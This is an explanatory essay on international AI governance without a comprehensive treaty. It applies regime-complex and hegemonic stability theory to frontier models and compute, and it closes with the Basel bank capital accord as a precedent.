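# Regime complexity in international AI governance without a comprehensive treaty

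## What a regime complex is, and why AI has no comprehensive treaty

International AI governance is the rules, agreements and institutions through which states try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Much of it concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run them. As of early December 2026, there is no comprehensive treaty, meaning a single binding agreement that covers both subjects and that all the leading AI states have joined. States have built partial arrangements instead. The United States controls exports of AI chips, the European Union regulates general-purpose models, summits have produced voluntary commitments, the United Nations has opened its own forums, and the United States and China each seek partner countries.

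The institutions that govern AI internationally form what political scientists call a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that nobody has the authority to rank. It is uncertain whether they are splitting into rival regimes, whose rules conflict or whose memberships exclude each other, and whether a leading power could stop the split. Most of the concepts for judging this come from research on trade, seeds and the climate, where states faced the same problem earlier.

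### Regimes, and complexes of them

Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, defined a regime as a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge in an area of international relations. Most later writers use this definition. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct. Norms are standards of behaviour, expressed as rights and obligations. Rules prescribe or forbid specific acts, and decision-making procedures are the accepted ways of making collective choices. In nuclear affairs, for example, the belief that more nuclear states would increase danger is a principle, the duty of states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them is a norm, and the requirement to admit inspectors is a rule.

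A regime is more durable than a bargain. Under a regime, states give something up now because they expect others to do likewise later. Krasner takes a contrasting example from Robert Jervis: the belligerents in the Korean War observed certain limits, such as not bombing sanctuaries, but these did not amount to a regime because they rested on short-term calculation. A regime can survive changes to its rules, but if states abandon its principles and norms, it has ended or a new one has replaced it. Susan Strange thought the concept misleading because such arrangements collapse as soon as bargaining power or national interest shifts. Her objection is especially relevant to AI, where both shift quickly.

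Many subjects have several regimes at once. Raustiala and Victor's *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004) defined a regime complex as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". It studied the rules on who owns seeds and plant genes, and found five international bodies or agreements involved: a convention on plant breeders' rights, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a network of crop gene banks, the intellectual property agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the Convention on Biological Diversity. The WTO may have more political influence than the biodiversity convention, but neither ranks above the other in international law, so a decision in one does not override a decision in the other.

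This arrangement rewards forum shopping, in which states choose whichever of several overlapping institutions is most likely to give them the result they want. Developing countries had the votes in the FAO and used them in 1983 to declare plant genes the common heritage of mankind. The United States preferred the trade negotiations, where it could tie patent protection to access to its market. Developing countries then used the biodiversity talks to demand a share of the profits. Raustiala and Victor point out that the WTO and the biodiversity convention had broadly the same members but produced diverging rules, partly because trade ministries negotiated the WTO rules and environment ministries negotiated the convention.

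A dissatisfied state can also found a new body. Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, call this competitive regime creation, in which a coalition builds an institution to contest the rules or practices of an existing one. Donor countries, international organisations and private foundations did this in global health when they created the vaccine alliance GAVI and other funds outside the World Health Organization. Success depends on an outside option, which is what a state gets if it stays out of an agreement or joins a rival one. A coalition with an outside option can normally expect concessions, because the existing body stands to lose authority, but a coalition without one has to live with the institution it dislikes. The contest begins when bargaining fails because other members do not believe the threat or someone with a veto blocks the reform.

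Founding a competing institution need not cause a permanent split. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling*, a later study of development finance and other cases, argues that the move is valuable because it is expensive. Cooperation suffers at first, but the coalition has shown that it is serious, and the two institutions may then reach an agreement.

### Climate governance as a worked example

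A draft of *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2010) places regime complexes in the middle of a continuum. One end is a fully integrated institution with comprehensive, hierarchical rules, and the other is a scattered set of institutions with no core and few or no links between them. The parts of a regime complex are connected but have no overall design.

The centre of climate diplomacy is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, which nearly every state has joined. Its Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for industrialised countries only, and the United States never ratified it. Many other efforts developed around these two treaties. The administration of George W. Bush set up a six-country partnership on clean technology and then a forum of the largest emitters. The G20 took up fossil fuel subsidies. The World Bank organised a fund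 against deforestation while UN talks on the same subject stalled. The European Union and California built carbon markets. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, also belongs on the list because some studies estimate that it had a larger effect on warming gases than Kyoto did.

Keohane and Victor give three reasons for this outcome. First, climate change is several different problems, including cutting emissions, paying poor countries to adapt and sharing technology, and no single institution suits them all. Second, states' interests diverge. Small groups of states make arrangements that benefit themselves and then defend them, while the concessions that a universal deal would require seem too great. Third, the European Union committed early to binding targets and shaped its domestic policy around them, so it had little wish to renegotiate the design when others wanted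 a different one.

A regime complex offered flexibility across issues and the ability to adapt over time. States could accept some constraints without waiting for agreement on all of them, and could try several methods at once. Kyoto showed the drawbacks of relying on a single regime. Its offset scheme let rich countries earn credits by financing emissions cuts in poor ones. Keohane and Victor cite estimates that two-thirds or more of the credits represented no real reduction. The politics of the UN process made the scheme very hard to fix. Kazakhstan also tried for over a decade to join the countries with emissions targets, but the procedures kept it out.

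A regime complex also has real drawbacks. Overlapping bodies can block one another, and states can choose the forum with the weakest standards. Keohane and Victor concede that a legitimate, adaptable and effective comprehensive regime would probably be better, but they argue that a regime complex should be compared with the treaty states would actually sign, which tends to be weak. In the published article, Keohane and Victor (2011) saw little reason to believe that the emerging climate regime complex would cut emissions fast enough to hold warming to two degrees. They therefore present a regime complex as the best available option, which may still not be good enough.

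### Three grades of fragmentation

Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues (2009), in *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures*, sort regime complexes into three grades of fragmentation. Fragmentation is synergistic when one core institution includes almost all countries and the other arrangements are closely integrated with it. It is cooperative when the institutions are only loosely connected and some important states stay outside the core, but there is enough integration to prevent open conflict. It is conflictive when the institutions have little connection to one another, their principles conflict, and major states back different ones.

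The criteria behind these grades lead to three questions about any set of institutions: who may join, whether their rules conflict, and whether anything reconciles those rules.

| Grade | Who may join? | Do the rules conflict? | Does anything reconcile them? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergistic | All relevant states, and they support the same institutions | No, the core norms form one system | Yes, a core institution | Ozone layer |
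| Cooperative | Some states stay outside but still cooperate | Not openly, though the fit may be unclear | Partly, through loose links | Climate |
| Conflictive | Major states support different institutions | Yes | Little or nothing | Plant genes |

An institution can be formally open to every state and still fail to attract some of them. The United States could have joined Kyoto but chose to stay out, and an institution that admits everyone on terms its founders wrote may attract only states friendly to them. Negotiators can reconcile treaties by modest means. They often insert a savings clause, which states how a new treaty relates to existing ones. Raustiala and Victor describe the hard bargaining over such a clause when states drew up a protocol on trade in genetically modified organisms against the background of WTO law.

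Real cases mix the three grades. Biermann and colleagues found traces of each in climate governance, which they judged cooperative overall. The American-led technology partnership came closest to conflict because it offered governments a way to act on climate without binding targets. In 2007 the European Union threatened to boycott the next meeting of the American-led forum of large economies unless the UN conference in Bali produced a result.

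Biermann and colleagues regard every area of world politics as fragmented to some degree. More commonly, fragmentation means only the bad end of their scale, where institutions have separate memberships or conflicting rules and nothing reconciles them. This narrower sense is more useful for asking whether AI governance is splitting, because the existence of many institutions isn't enough to show fragmentation. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) already described AI governance as a regime complex with no central institution in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, before most of today's institutions existed.

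### Why models and chips are the things to govern

AI causes harm across borders, and the companies that develop it also operate across borders. Governments that want to act on the most capable systems have two main points of contact, which differ physically.

A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost and send it anywhere, and a developer who publishes the weights cannot recall them. Rules on frontier AI therefore have to apply mostly to the developer and mostly before release, through safety tests, protection against theft and conditions on use.

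Chips are easier to track than models. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced processors, running for weeks or months in data centres that draw as much electricity as a town. Inspectors can count these chips, and few companies can make them. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the leading AI processors, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced designs. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the supply of the fast memory used alongside them. ASML in the Netherlands is the only commercial supplier of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A handful of governments can therefore grant or refuse access to compute, which nobody can do with a published model.

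Controls on chips also have gaps. A foreign customer can rent computing time over the internet without any hardware crossing a border, smugglers can resell processors in small lots, and better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute. Running a copied model also takes far fewer chips than training it did. A comprehensive treaty would have to cover both chips and models, because inspectors who only counted chips would not know what the chips were being used for, and they would have very little to inspect if the treaty covered only models.

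### What a comprehensive treaty would contain

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) sets out the most developed treaty proposal, a framework convention on AI modelled on environmental law. Under this model, states first conclude a general treaty that sets objectives, broad duties and standing bodies, usually a regular conference of the parties and a secretariat. They then fill in the details through later agreements called protocols. The UN climate convention and its Kyoto Protocol follow this pattern.

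For AI, the general treaty could prohibit certain systems or uses, build scientific consensus on risks, harmonise safety standards, share the technology's benefits, provide for emergencies and monitor compliance. A protocol could then cover AI safety and model evaluation. Covering compute as well would require something like a duty on states to declare large data centres and account for advanced chips.

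Villalobos and Maas recognize that the model's weakness is its vagueness. States may treat a minimum duty as their only duty, and they may never agree on the protocols. Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid treaty, with precise obligations where governments already agree and general ones elsewhere. It would also list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. To encourage states to join, they would offer incentives, for instance by making access to markets or AI-related benefits depend on compliance, much as the nuclear non-proliferation regime offers peaceful nuclear technology to states that forgo weapons.

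AI already has one framework convention, opened for signature in September 2024 by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. Villalobos and Maas consider it a significant achievement, but with large gaps. Outside states need the unanimous consent of its parties to join, and it makes exceptions for private actors, national security, defence and activities before deployment, which together make up most of what a treaty on frontier AI would be meant to cover.

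### Why none exists

Strategic rivalry is the most basic obstacle to a comprehensive treaty. Tallberg and colleagues compare it to the nuclear race, in which a relative lead brought such large benefits that competitors had reason to neglect safety. Krasner had observed much earlier that regimes are rare in security matters and cannot work where each state tries only to widen the gap between itself and others. Rivalry over AI is less absolute, because no government gains from an accident it cannot contain. But a limit that protects everyone may also preserve one state's lead, so the state behind will want different terms from the state ahead.

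The difficulty of verifying compliance makes mistrust harder to overcome. Nuclear inspectors can measure and seal fissile material. An inspector at a data centre may confirm how many chips it holds but still not know whether they are training a dangerous model or serving an ordinary product, since the same hardware does both. To find out, the inspector might have to examine code and weights that companies and armed forces guard closely. Villalobos and Maas want an institution that can verify compliance from the start, but accept that states may agree only to a basic system that the conference of the parties improves later.

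AI also develops faster than treaties do. Regulators know too little about a technology's effects when it is new, and by the time they know more, it has become hard to change. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. A framework convention is supposed to ease the dilemma by leaving the details to later protocols, but those can take many years. By the count of Villalobos and Maas, Kyoto entered into force eleven years after the climate convention and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after it. The ozone treaties were the exception, with the Montreal Protocol entering into force only four months after the Vienna Convention. Keohane and Victor stress that in that case industry found cheap substitutes for the banned chemicals. No comparable substitute would let a state give up frontier AI without losing much. The lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, whom Villalobos and Maas cite, points out that states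 usually choose a framework convention because they are deadlocked, and they then face the same deadlock when they negotiate the protocols.

Governments also want different things from a treaty. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, one led by the United States on safe, secure and trustworthy systems, and one led by China on helping poorer countries build capacity. The texts share a good deal of language, which Villalobos and Maas take as evidence of common ground. But they also thought the difference in emphasis could result in two separate treaties if the trends of the time continued. The United States and its allies might conclude one on model safety, with duties light enough to preserve their lead. In reaction, countries that felt excluded might conclude another, with China's encouragement, on sharing the benefits of AI and on strict measures against its risks.

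## What hegemonic stability theory predicts

Hegemonic stability theory is the claim that open and stable international rules depend on one dominant state, or hegemon, supplying or enforcing them. If the theory is right, the United States and China could end up sponsoring separate AI treaties because neither is strong enough, or willing enough, to provide a common one. Political scientists and economists developed the idea in the 1970s to explain the world economy. Few now accept its simplest form, in which a hegemon is both necessary and sufficient for order. Later work makes narrower claims, which are more useful for studying AI governance because a case can contradict them.

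### Kindleberger and the missing stabiliser

The economist Charles Kindleberger set out the first version of hegemonic stability theory in *The World in Depression* (1973) to explain why the slump that began in 1929 was so deep and long. According to Cohen (2008), in *A Really Big Question*, Kindleberger thought some country had to keep its market relatively open to imports, lend long-term when other economies were weak, and provide short-term finance in a crisis.

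These functions matter because slumps spread. A country that can neither sell its goods nor borrow has to cut its imports, so its trading partners lose sales. A large country can stop the spread by continuing to buy and lend, though its own producers then face more competition from cheap imports and some borrowers may never repay.

Britain had played this role before 1914, but no country did between the wars. Kindleberger's *The 1930s and the 1980s* (1988) describes the crisis of 1931, when financial failures spread from Austria to Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States. The new Bank for International Settlements tried to organise loans for Austria but was too small. The Bank of England considered Britain too weak to lend more to central Europe, and the United States and France did not yet recognise their international responsibilities. The United States had raised its tariffs in 1930,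 and more than forty countries retaliated. In the 1973 book, Kindleberger blamed the length and depth of the depression on "British inability and United States unwillingness" to stabilise the system.

Kindleberger treated economic stability as a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and one country's benefit does not reduce another's. Every country gains from a stable system even if it does nothing to maintain it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding. In Kindleberger's account, a leading country pays more than its share and tolerates the free riders. Eichengreen (1996) points out in *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Economic Analysis* that Kindleberger meant this as an interpretation of one historical episode, and that later writers turned it into a theory of almost everything nations do together.

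### Leaders who serve themselves

The political scientists who took up the idea gave the leader more selfish motives. Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, argued that a dominant state wants open trade because openness raises its income, growth and power. It gains power because it would lose less than its partners if trade stopped, so it can threaten to stop it. Its losses would be smaller because foreign trade makes up a small part of its very large economy and because workers in a developed economy can change jobs more easily.

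A dominant state can also draw others into an open trading system by offering access to its market, withholding grants, or competing ruinously with a weaker state in third countries. Britain used military force to open India and parts of Latin America and Africa to trade. After 1945 the United States used economic pressure to make Britain give up its system of imperial trade preferences. Krasner thought openness could also arise among many small, developed states. He thought it least likely among a few very large states at different levels of development, because each would gain only modestly and the less developed ones would become more vulnerable.

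Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) extended the argument from trade to international order. In Cohen's summary, the most powerful members of a system create its rules to advance their own interests. Power then shifts, and rising states try to change the rules for as long as they expect to gain more than they lose. Order lasts only until a serious challenger appears. On this view, China's preference for different AI rules is to be expected, since a rising power would want to revise any rules that an established power had written.

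Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguishes a benevolent version of the theory, in which the leader pays for order, from a coercive one, in which the leader makes others pay. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, identify a deeper disagreement. Kindleberger assumed that all countries would gain from stability and that the problem was getting someone to provide it. Gilpin and Krasner argued that a state may reject a rule that makes it richer if the rule makes a rival richer still, because the rival could turn the extra wealth into military strength. If the United States and China think about AI this way, an offer to pay for shared rules won't be enough to establish them.

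### Who will pay

To illustrate the benevolent version, suppose that a rule would bring the world benefits worth 100 and cost 40 to run, and that every state benefits whether or not it pays.

| Who pays | Benefit to those who pay | Cost | Net gain | Will they supply the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state with half the benefit | 50 | 40 | 10 | Yes |
| One state with 35 per cent | 35 | 40 | −5 | No |
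| Two states with 35 and 30 per cent | 65 | 40 | 25 | Yes, if they can agree on shares |

Suppose a rule costs 40 to supply and brings the world a benefit of 100. A state that receives half the benefit is a hegemon in Kindleberger's sense, because it gains even if it pays the whole cost, while the others get 50 without paying. A state that receives 35 per cent would lose by acting alone, even though the world would gain 60. But it can supply the rule together with a state that receives 30 per cent, and neither is worse off if the larger partner pays between 10 and 35 and the smaller pays the rest.

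The two states can also hold each other to the bargain. Neither gains by paying alone, so if one stops, the other will too, and the first loses its own benefit. The economist Thomas Schelling called this a k-group, meaning a group small enough for each member to make its contribution conditional on the others'. The group becomes fragile if it grows, because if a third state with 20 per cent of the benefit joins, any two of the three could cover the cost, and each can hope that the other two will.

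Snidal used this reasoning to argue that hegemony is only a special case of cooperation, and that a hegemon's decline may even improve matters. The example shows part of the reason. A leader with half the benefit cannot credibly threaten to withdraw the rule, because everyone knows that it gains 10 by supplying it alone. If its share falls to 35 per cent, the threat becomes credible and the second state has to help. With the cost split equally, the leader gains 15, more than the 10 it gained when it had half the benefit. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, considered Snidal's proof unsound but reached a similar conclusion with a different model.

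Foreign aid followed this pattern during the Cold War. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008) argue in *Choosing How to Cooperate* that the United States at first provided aid almost alone, and could make its aid conditional on its allies' contributions only after their economies had grown. Bailin (2001) argues in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* that a group of great powers replaced the United States as hegemon of the world economy from the mid-1970s.

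In the coercive version of the theory, the leader can make other states contribute. A state with 35 per cent of the benefit can then supply the rule if it collects 10 from the others, which leaves it with a gain of 5. It has no reason to stop at 10. If it could collect 55, it would cover the whole cost of 40 and gain 50, while the others kept 10 of their 65. Their outside option limits how much the leader can collect.

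### Does order need a hegemon?

Robert Keohane, who gave the theory its name in 1980, was also its most influential critic. In *After Hegemony* (1984), he pointed out that the logic of public goods does not limit leadership to one state. He also argued that regimes can outlast the hegemon that built them. States that expect to deal with one another repeatedly can punish cheating by withholding cooperation later, and an existing regime makes cheating easier to spot and new bargains easier to reach. States may therefore keep a regime they could not have built from scratch.

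A defender of the theory can reply that somebody still has to create the rules. This reply is stronger for AI than for trade, because states have hardly any binding international rules on frontier AI to inherit.

The theory also assumes that order is a public good, and Snidal thought this greatly limited the cases it applies to. Market access, for example, is not a public good, because governments can deny it to other countries. *The Mysterious Case of Vanishing Hegemony* (Russett 1985) attributes much of the continuity after 1945 to private goods that particularly benefited the United States. Other benefits are club goods, which members share and can deny to outsiders, so a leader that supplies them has less to fear from free riders.

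Stone and colleagues put the choice between public and club goods into a formal model. The leader decides how much effort, *a*, to demand from each participant. If it shuts out states that don't contribute, every state joins, and the leader chooses *a* to maximise

(*W* + *w*)*a*^*b* − *a*^*c* − *m*

where *W* is the combined size of the other states, *w* is the leader's own size, *a*^*c* is the cost of the effort and *m* is the cost of keeping outsiders out. The exponent *b* is below one, so extra effort brings diminishing returns. Exclusion costs the same whatever the size of the leader, but a larger leader gains more from it. It wants deeper commitments, which fewer states would accept under an open arrangement, and its threats to punish free riders by stopping cooperation are less believable. Above some size, therefore, the leader prefers a closed regime.

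This result contradicts the older view that hegemons favour openness. Stone and colleagues attribute the open institutions of the late 1940s to the Soviet threat, which meant the United States needed strong allies and could not risk excluding them. They also find that, where exclusion is impractical, larger leaders are more willing to pay for institutions that catch cheating quickly, because their size makes it harder for them to get others to contribute.

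David Lake concluded in 1993 that scholars had been arguing about two theories under one name. In Cohen's summary, leadership theory explains how states produce stability, while hegemony theory uses national trade preferences to explain when the world economy is open. Evidence for one therefore does little to support the other. A leading AI state might well want the world to buy its chips and models without wanting to pay for shared safety rules.

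The historical record gives the theory only partial support. Krasner tested his own argument on six periods of trade, and it explained three of them.

| Period | Leading power | Trade | Does the argument fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain, rising | Opening | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Britain, in relative decline | Closing modestly | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain, still declining | Opening | No |
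| 1919–1939 | United States, largest economy | Closing | No |
| 1945–1960 | United States, dominant | Opening | Yes |
| 1960–early 1970s | United States, in relative decline | Still opening | No |

Krasner explains the failures by arguing that policy lags behind power. Britain's bankers and exporters grew strong under free trade and defended it after British power had faded. American industries that had grown up behind tariffs resisted lowering them, and it took a depression and a world war to change American policy. The explanation is plausible but hard to test because, as Webb and Krasner admit, nobody had analysed the lags systematically.

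They also found that American decline had been smaller than most writers assumed. The US share of output in the OECD, a group of industrialised countries, fell from 58 per cent in 1953 to 40 per cent in 1970, but was still 40 per cent in 1986. Trade may have stayed open either because it no longer needed a hegemon or because the United States still was one.

Other historical evidence is also mixed. Eichengreen examined the creation, operation and collapse of three monetary systems and found evidence for and against the theory. Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas (2025), in *Equilibrium Trade Regimes*, cite research covering 180 years in which the presence of a hegemon was associated with more trade agreements and more effective ones. A hegemon probably helps, but the evidence does not show that order requires one. Britain and the United States are the only two hegemons to study, which is too few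 to support a much stronger conclusion.

Webb and Krasner consider the Cold War the most important part of the explanation. The open economy of those years included only the American side. Allies did not have to worry much about which of them gained more, because a richer ally made all of them safer. The United States restricted trade with the Soviet bloc, even though this hurt its own exporters and annoyed its allies. A leader with a powerful rival may therefore offer its allies generous rules and deny its rival the same benefits, which would divide the world between the two powers.

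### When the great powers disagree

Daniel Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* (2007) examines what happens when there is more than one leader. Drezner studied the regulation of the world economy and defined great powers by the size of their internal markets. He argued that the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree with one another and whether their preferences are close to those of other states.

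| | Other states want much the same as the great powers | Other states want something different |
|---|---|---|
| **Great powers agree** | Harmonised standards | Club standards |
| **Great powers disagree** | Rival standards | Sham standards |

Harmonised standards are the easy case, where everyone adopts and keeps the same rules. If the great powers agree but many other states object, the great powers write the rules in a small forum that the objectors cannot block, then use their markets to press outsiders to comply. Bank capital rules and the nuclear suppliers' guidelines both began in such forums.

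Rival standards emerge when the great powers disagree but each can find states close enough to its own position to follow it. Each power then tries to win more followers. This happened with trade in genetically modified crops, where the United States and the European Union supported different rules. Sham standards emerge when the great powers disagree and other states do not want what either of them offers. Governments may still sign a common text, but nobody enforces it.

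A sham standard is easy to mistake for success, because it may have more signatures than any of the other three. Identifying one requires checking whether governments changed what they did after signing. Drezner's scheme also needs some adjustment for AI, where control of chips and models gives a state influence that the size of its market does not reflect. But adding a third or fourth great power to an agreement still makes little difference if the two strongest want different things.

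### Why a strong leader may have to bind itself

Smaller states may keep away from a very powerful leader, even when it offers them something useful, because they fear it will change the terms once they depend on it.

Suppose the rule in the earlier example works only if the smaller states join, and they must first spend 10 on adapting to it. The leader gets 35 per cent of the benefit and asks them for 50. Their share is worth 65, so they would come out 5 ahead. But once they have spent the 10, the leader can raise its charge to 64, and they would still do slightly better by paying than by leaving, for a total loss of 9. If they foresee this, they will not join, and the leader will get nothing. A binding limit of 50 on the charge would leave them with 5 and the leader with 45.

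A weaker leader might be able to raise the charge only to 54. The smaller states would still gain 1, so they would join even without a limit. The leader would then make 49 and have no reason to accept a limit that reduced this to 45.

Carvalho and colleagues build a model of the trading system around this difference. They call a leader a hegemon if it is so large that other countries won't deal with it unless rules restrain it, and dominant if they will deal with it anyway. A hegemon therefore prefers rules, while a dominant state prefers to bargain from strength. The model assumes these preferences, based on earlier research on trade. Its results concern what happens as countries rise and fall and each leader decides whether to keep the system it inherited.

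Only a hegemon will take on the burden of creating rules. But a dominant state may keep existing rules if it expects to lose its lead and wants protection when another country takes over. For the rules to last, countries must be patient, leadership must change hands often enough, and the burden of creating the rules must be moderate. If the burden is very small, leaders drop the rules when it suits them and later hegemons restore them. If it is very large, not even a hegemon will take it on. By Carvalho and colleagues' figures, the United States had more than 45 per cent of world output at its peak after the Second World War, when it sponsored the postwar trade rules. In 2023 it had 26 per cent and China had 17 per cent.

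Under the model, the outlook for AI governance is poor if the United States is merely dominant, since there is no established set of rules for it to maintain. The United States may be closer to a hegemon in compute than in world output, because an American company designs most of the leading chips. A government that thinks an early lead in AI will become permanent has little reason to prepare for losing it, so it will be less willing to bind itself than a government that expects rivals to catch up.

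Carvalho and colleagues leave out the possibility of rules that bind the leader but cover only some countries. Such an arrangement could combine their argument with that of Stone and colleagues. A powerful leader would exclude outsiders to stop free riding and accept limits on itself to reassure the members.

### Two leaders at once

*Competing powers and global leadership in the 21st century* (2025) is more hopeful about the rivalry between the United States and China. It describes them as dual hegemons that both contribute to global stability for now. China concentrates on public goods related to trade, and the United States on those related to security. Together, these goods encourage other countries to keep their economies open, even though the two powers do not act as partners.

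Dual hegemony works best when the two states provide different things. If both offer chips, models and technical standards, a third country may have to choose between them, and each leader may make its offer conditional on that country refusing the other's. Dual hegemony in trade and security is therefore weak evidence that the two states could share leadership in AI.

Carvalho and colleagues also find problems with having two leaders. Rules may require both to cooperate. If one can sustain the rules alone, the other will be tempted to free-ride. Each can also gain by exploiting its market power, and gains most when the other holds back. Rules are easier to sustain among several smaller leaders than between two large ones, because the smaller ones have less market power to exploit.

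This is compatible with Snidal's argument about small groups because the two arguments concern different problems. Two states can share the burden of preventing a harm that would affect both, but they will find it much harder to give up advantages that each has over everyone else. The United States and China could therefore cooperate on AI accidents while competing for customers and partners, and successful cooperation would not mean that the competition was about to end.

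### Leaders who cannot and leaders who will not

Kindleberger explained the 1930s by arguing that Britain could no longer lead and the United States was unwilling to. These two failures need different remedies. Partners can help a leader that lacks resources by paying part of the cost, but they can do much less when a leader's voters, companies or legislature do not want to use the resources it has.

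Krasner shows how domestic politics can stop a capable state from leading. Congressional committees set American tariffs in the 1920s and were open to almost any industry that wanted protection. When industries disagreed, the committees raised tariffs for all of them. Congress gave more power over trade to the president, who was less exposed to these demands, only after the Depression.

But even this standard example of unwillingness is not entirely clear. In the late 1920s the American share of world trade was only 26 per cent larger than the next country's, whereas Britain's in the late nineteenth century had been about twice as large as any other country's. Krasner was sure that the United States had made little effort to create an open system, but he did not settle whether it could have done so if it had tried.

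The best way to tell whether a leader cannot or will not impose rules is to look at what it offered and how others responded. A leader that cannot makes serious offers or threats, and others refuse, evade them or find another supplier. A leader that will not makes no such offer, or withdraws one that others were ready to accept. Russett's distinction between a state's resources and its control over outcomes applies here, since a country may own most of the world's advanced chips and still fail to change what other governments do. A leader can also be both unable and unwilling, because a government may stop trying after it has failed.

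Carvalho and colleagues consider what the other members of the trading system could do about a leader that no longer wants the rules. They could go on without the leader, which would make the rules easier to defend but reduce the gains from trade. Or they could relax the rules enough to make it worthwhile for the leader to stay. In AI, a treaty without the United States would leave out the companies that build many of the most capable models, and a treaty relaxed enough to keep the United States in might not restrain those companies.

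### Five predictions for AI

The different versions of the theory do not always agree, so the following predictions need not stand or fall together.

1. No comprehensive treaty will emerge unless one state, or a small group, gains enough from it to cover the cost and is willing to pay. The prediction fails if all the leading AI states join a binding agreement on frontier AI safety and compute although none of them has carried an unusual share of the cost or put pressure on the rest.

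2. The United States and China will cooperate first against harms that threaten both, that neither can prevent alone, and where each can see what the other is doing. Repeated failure to agree on a rule that meets all these conditions would count against the prediction. So would an early binding agreement in an area where neither side can check on the other.

3. Leading powers will form closed clubs around benefits that they can cheaply withhold, such as chips, and will prefer open institutions for benefits that they cannot, such as a lower risk of accidents. The prediction fails if a leading power supplies advanced chips on equal terms to states that reject its rules, or shuts willing states out of safety arrangements that work better with more members.

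4. Smaller states will avoid depending on a leader that can change its terms at will, and more of them will join once it accepts limits on itself. The evidence against this would be states with a real alternative making expensive commitments, which they could not easily reverse, to a leader that had accepted no limits.

5. While the United States and China want different rules, the result will be rival standards where each has willing followers, and sham standards where other states want neither set. The prediction fails if the two continue to disagree but a common standard still changes what both of them do. It also fails if most other countries join the institutions of both powers and can follow both sets of rules without conflict.

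## Two earlier cases: bank capital rules and nuclear suppliers

In the 1970s, the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed on conditions for selling it, and in the 1980s bank regulators agreed on how much capital large banks must hold against losses. Neither group signed a treaty. The United States started both efforts and was the strongest participant, but it needed a few other states to succeed. Both cases therefore help test hegemonic stability theory and show what made common rules possible.

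### How the Basel Accord came about

A bank's capital is mainly the money its shareholders have invested and the profits it has kept. Capital absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, so a bank with more of it is safer. But capital costs a bank more than borrowed money does, so a bank that holds less can offer cheaper loans. If only one government raises its capital requirement, its banks become safer but less competitive.

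The United States faced this problem in the 1980s, when Latin American governments could no longer service their debts. According to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, the nine largest American commercial banks had lent 140 per cent of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil. The US government wanted the International Monetary Fund to lend these countries enough to keep paying, which required $8.4 billion from the United States. Congress agreed to pay but demanded higher capital requirements for banks. The banks objected that they already faced tough foreign competition, especially from Japan. Congress then linked the higher requirements to an international agreement.

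The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Quarterly Review* (1987) describes American regulators' own reasons for changing the rules. The existing guidelines treated a government bond and a risky loan alike. They also ignored fast-growing commitments that did not appear on a bank's balance sheet, such as guarantees of customers' debts. In January 1986 the regulators proposed a system that took account of risk, as the French and British systems already did. Most respondents supported it in principle, but many warned that foreign banks without comparable rules would undercut American ones. That autumn the regulators put the proposal on hold and began working on a joint version with the Bank of England.

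American and British regulators announced their agreement on 8 January 1987. In April, The Spectator (1987) reported that other European governments had no part in it and were annoyed when they heard. It added that the priority was to apply the standard in London, New York and then Tokyo. Foreign banks needed the approval of American and British regulators to operate in New York and London, and few large international banks could give up either city, so no one had to threaten them openly. Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, cites accounts in which Japan, West Germany and France accepted the framework because they feared that their banks would otherwise fall short of the standards in those two centres.

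Talks with Japan had begun in late 1986, and the hardest question was what to count as capital. Japanese banks owned shares that had risen far above their purchase price. Japan's regulators counted 70 per cent of these unrealised gains, known as hidden reserves, as capital, while the American and British rules counted none. In April 1987 the question passed to a committee of supervisors from twelve countries, which met in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements. The committee divided capital into two tiers. The first consisted of shareholders' equity, the only kind that all twelve accepted, and the second allowed other kinds, including 45 per cent of hidden reserves.

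The committee published its proposal in December 1987, and the central bank governors approved it in July 1988. Banks had until the end of 1992 to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, after weighting each asset by its risk. The effect on a loan of 100 depended on the borrower:

| Borrower | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Government of an OECD country | 0% | 0 |
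| Bank in an OECD country | 20% | 1.60 |
| Home buyer with a mortgage | 50% | 4 |
| Company | 100% | 8 |

The Basel Accord had no legal force until each country wrote it into its own rules, and nobody could punish a country that did not. Even so, Quillin, who studied the accord as non-binding law, found that more than 100 countries had implemented it by the late 1990s.

### Why other countries accepted the accord

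Kapstein, in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (1989), argues that regulators faced a conflict between keeping banks safe and keeping them competitive, and that a common standard let them do both. On this account, the accord provided the public good of a more stable banking system, and the United States and Britain led by moving first. One bank's failure could easily spread because banks lend heavily to one another. Simmons notes that claims on other banks averaged about 58 per cent of banks' total assets between 1983 and 1997.

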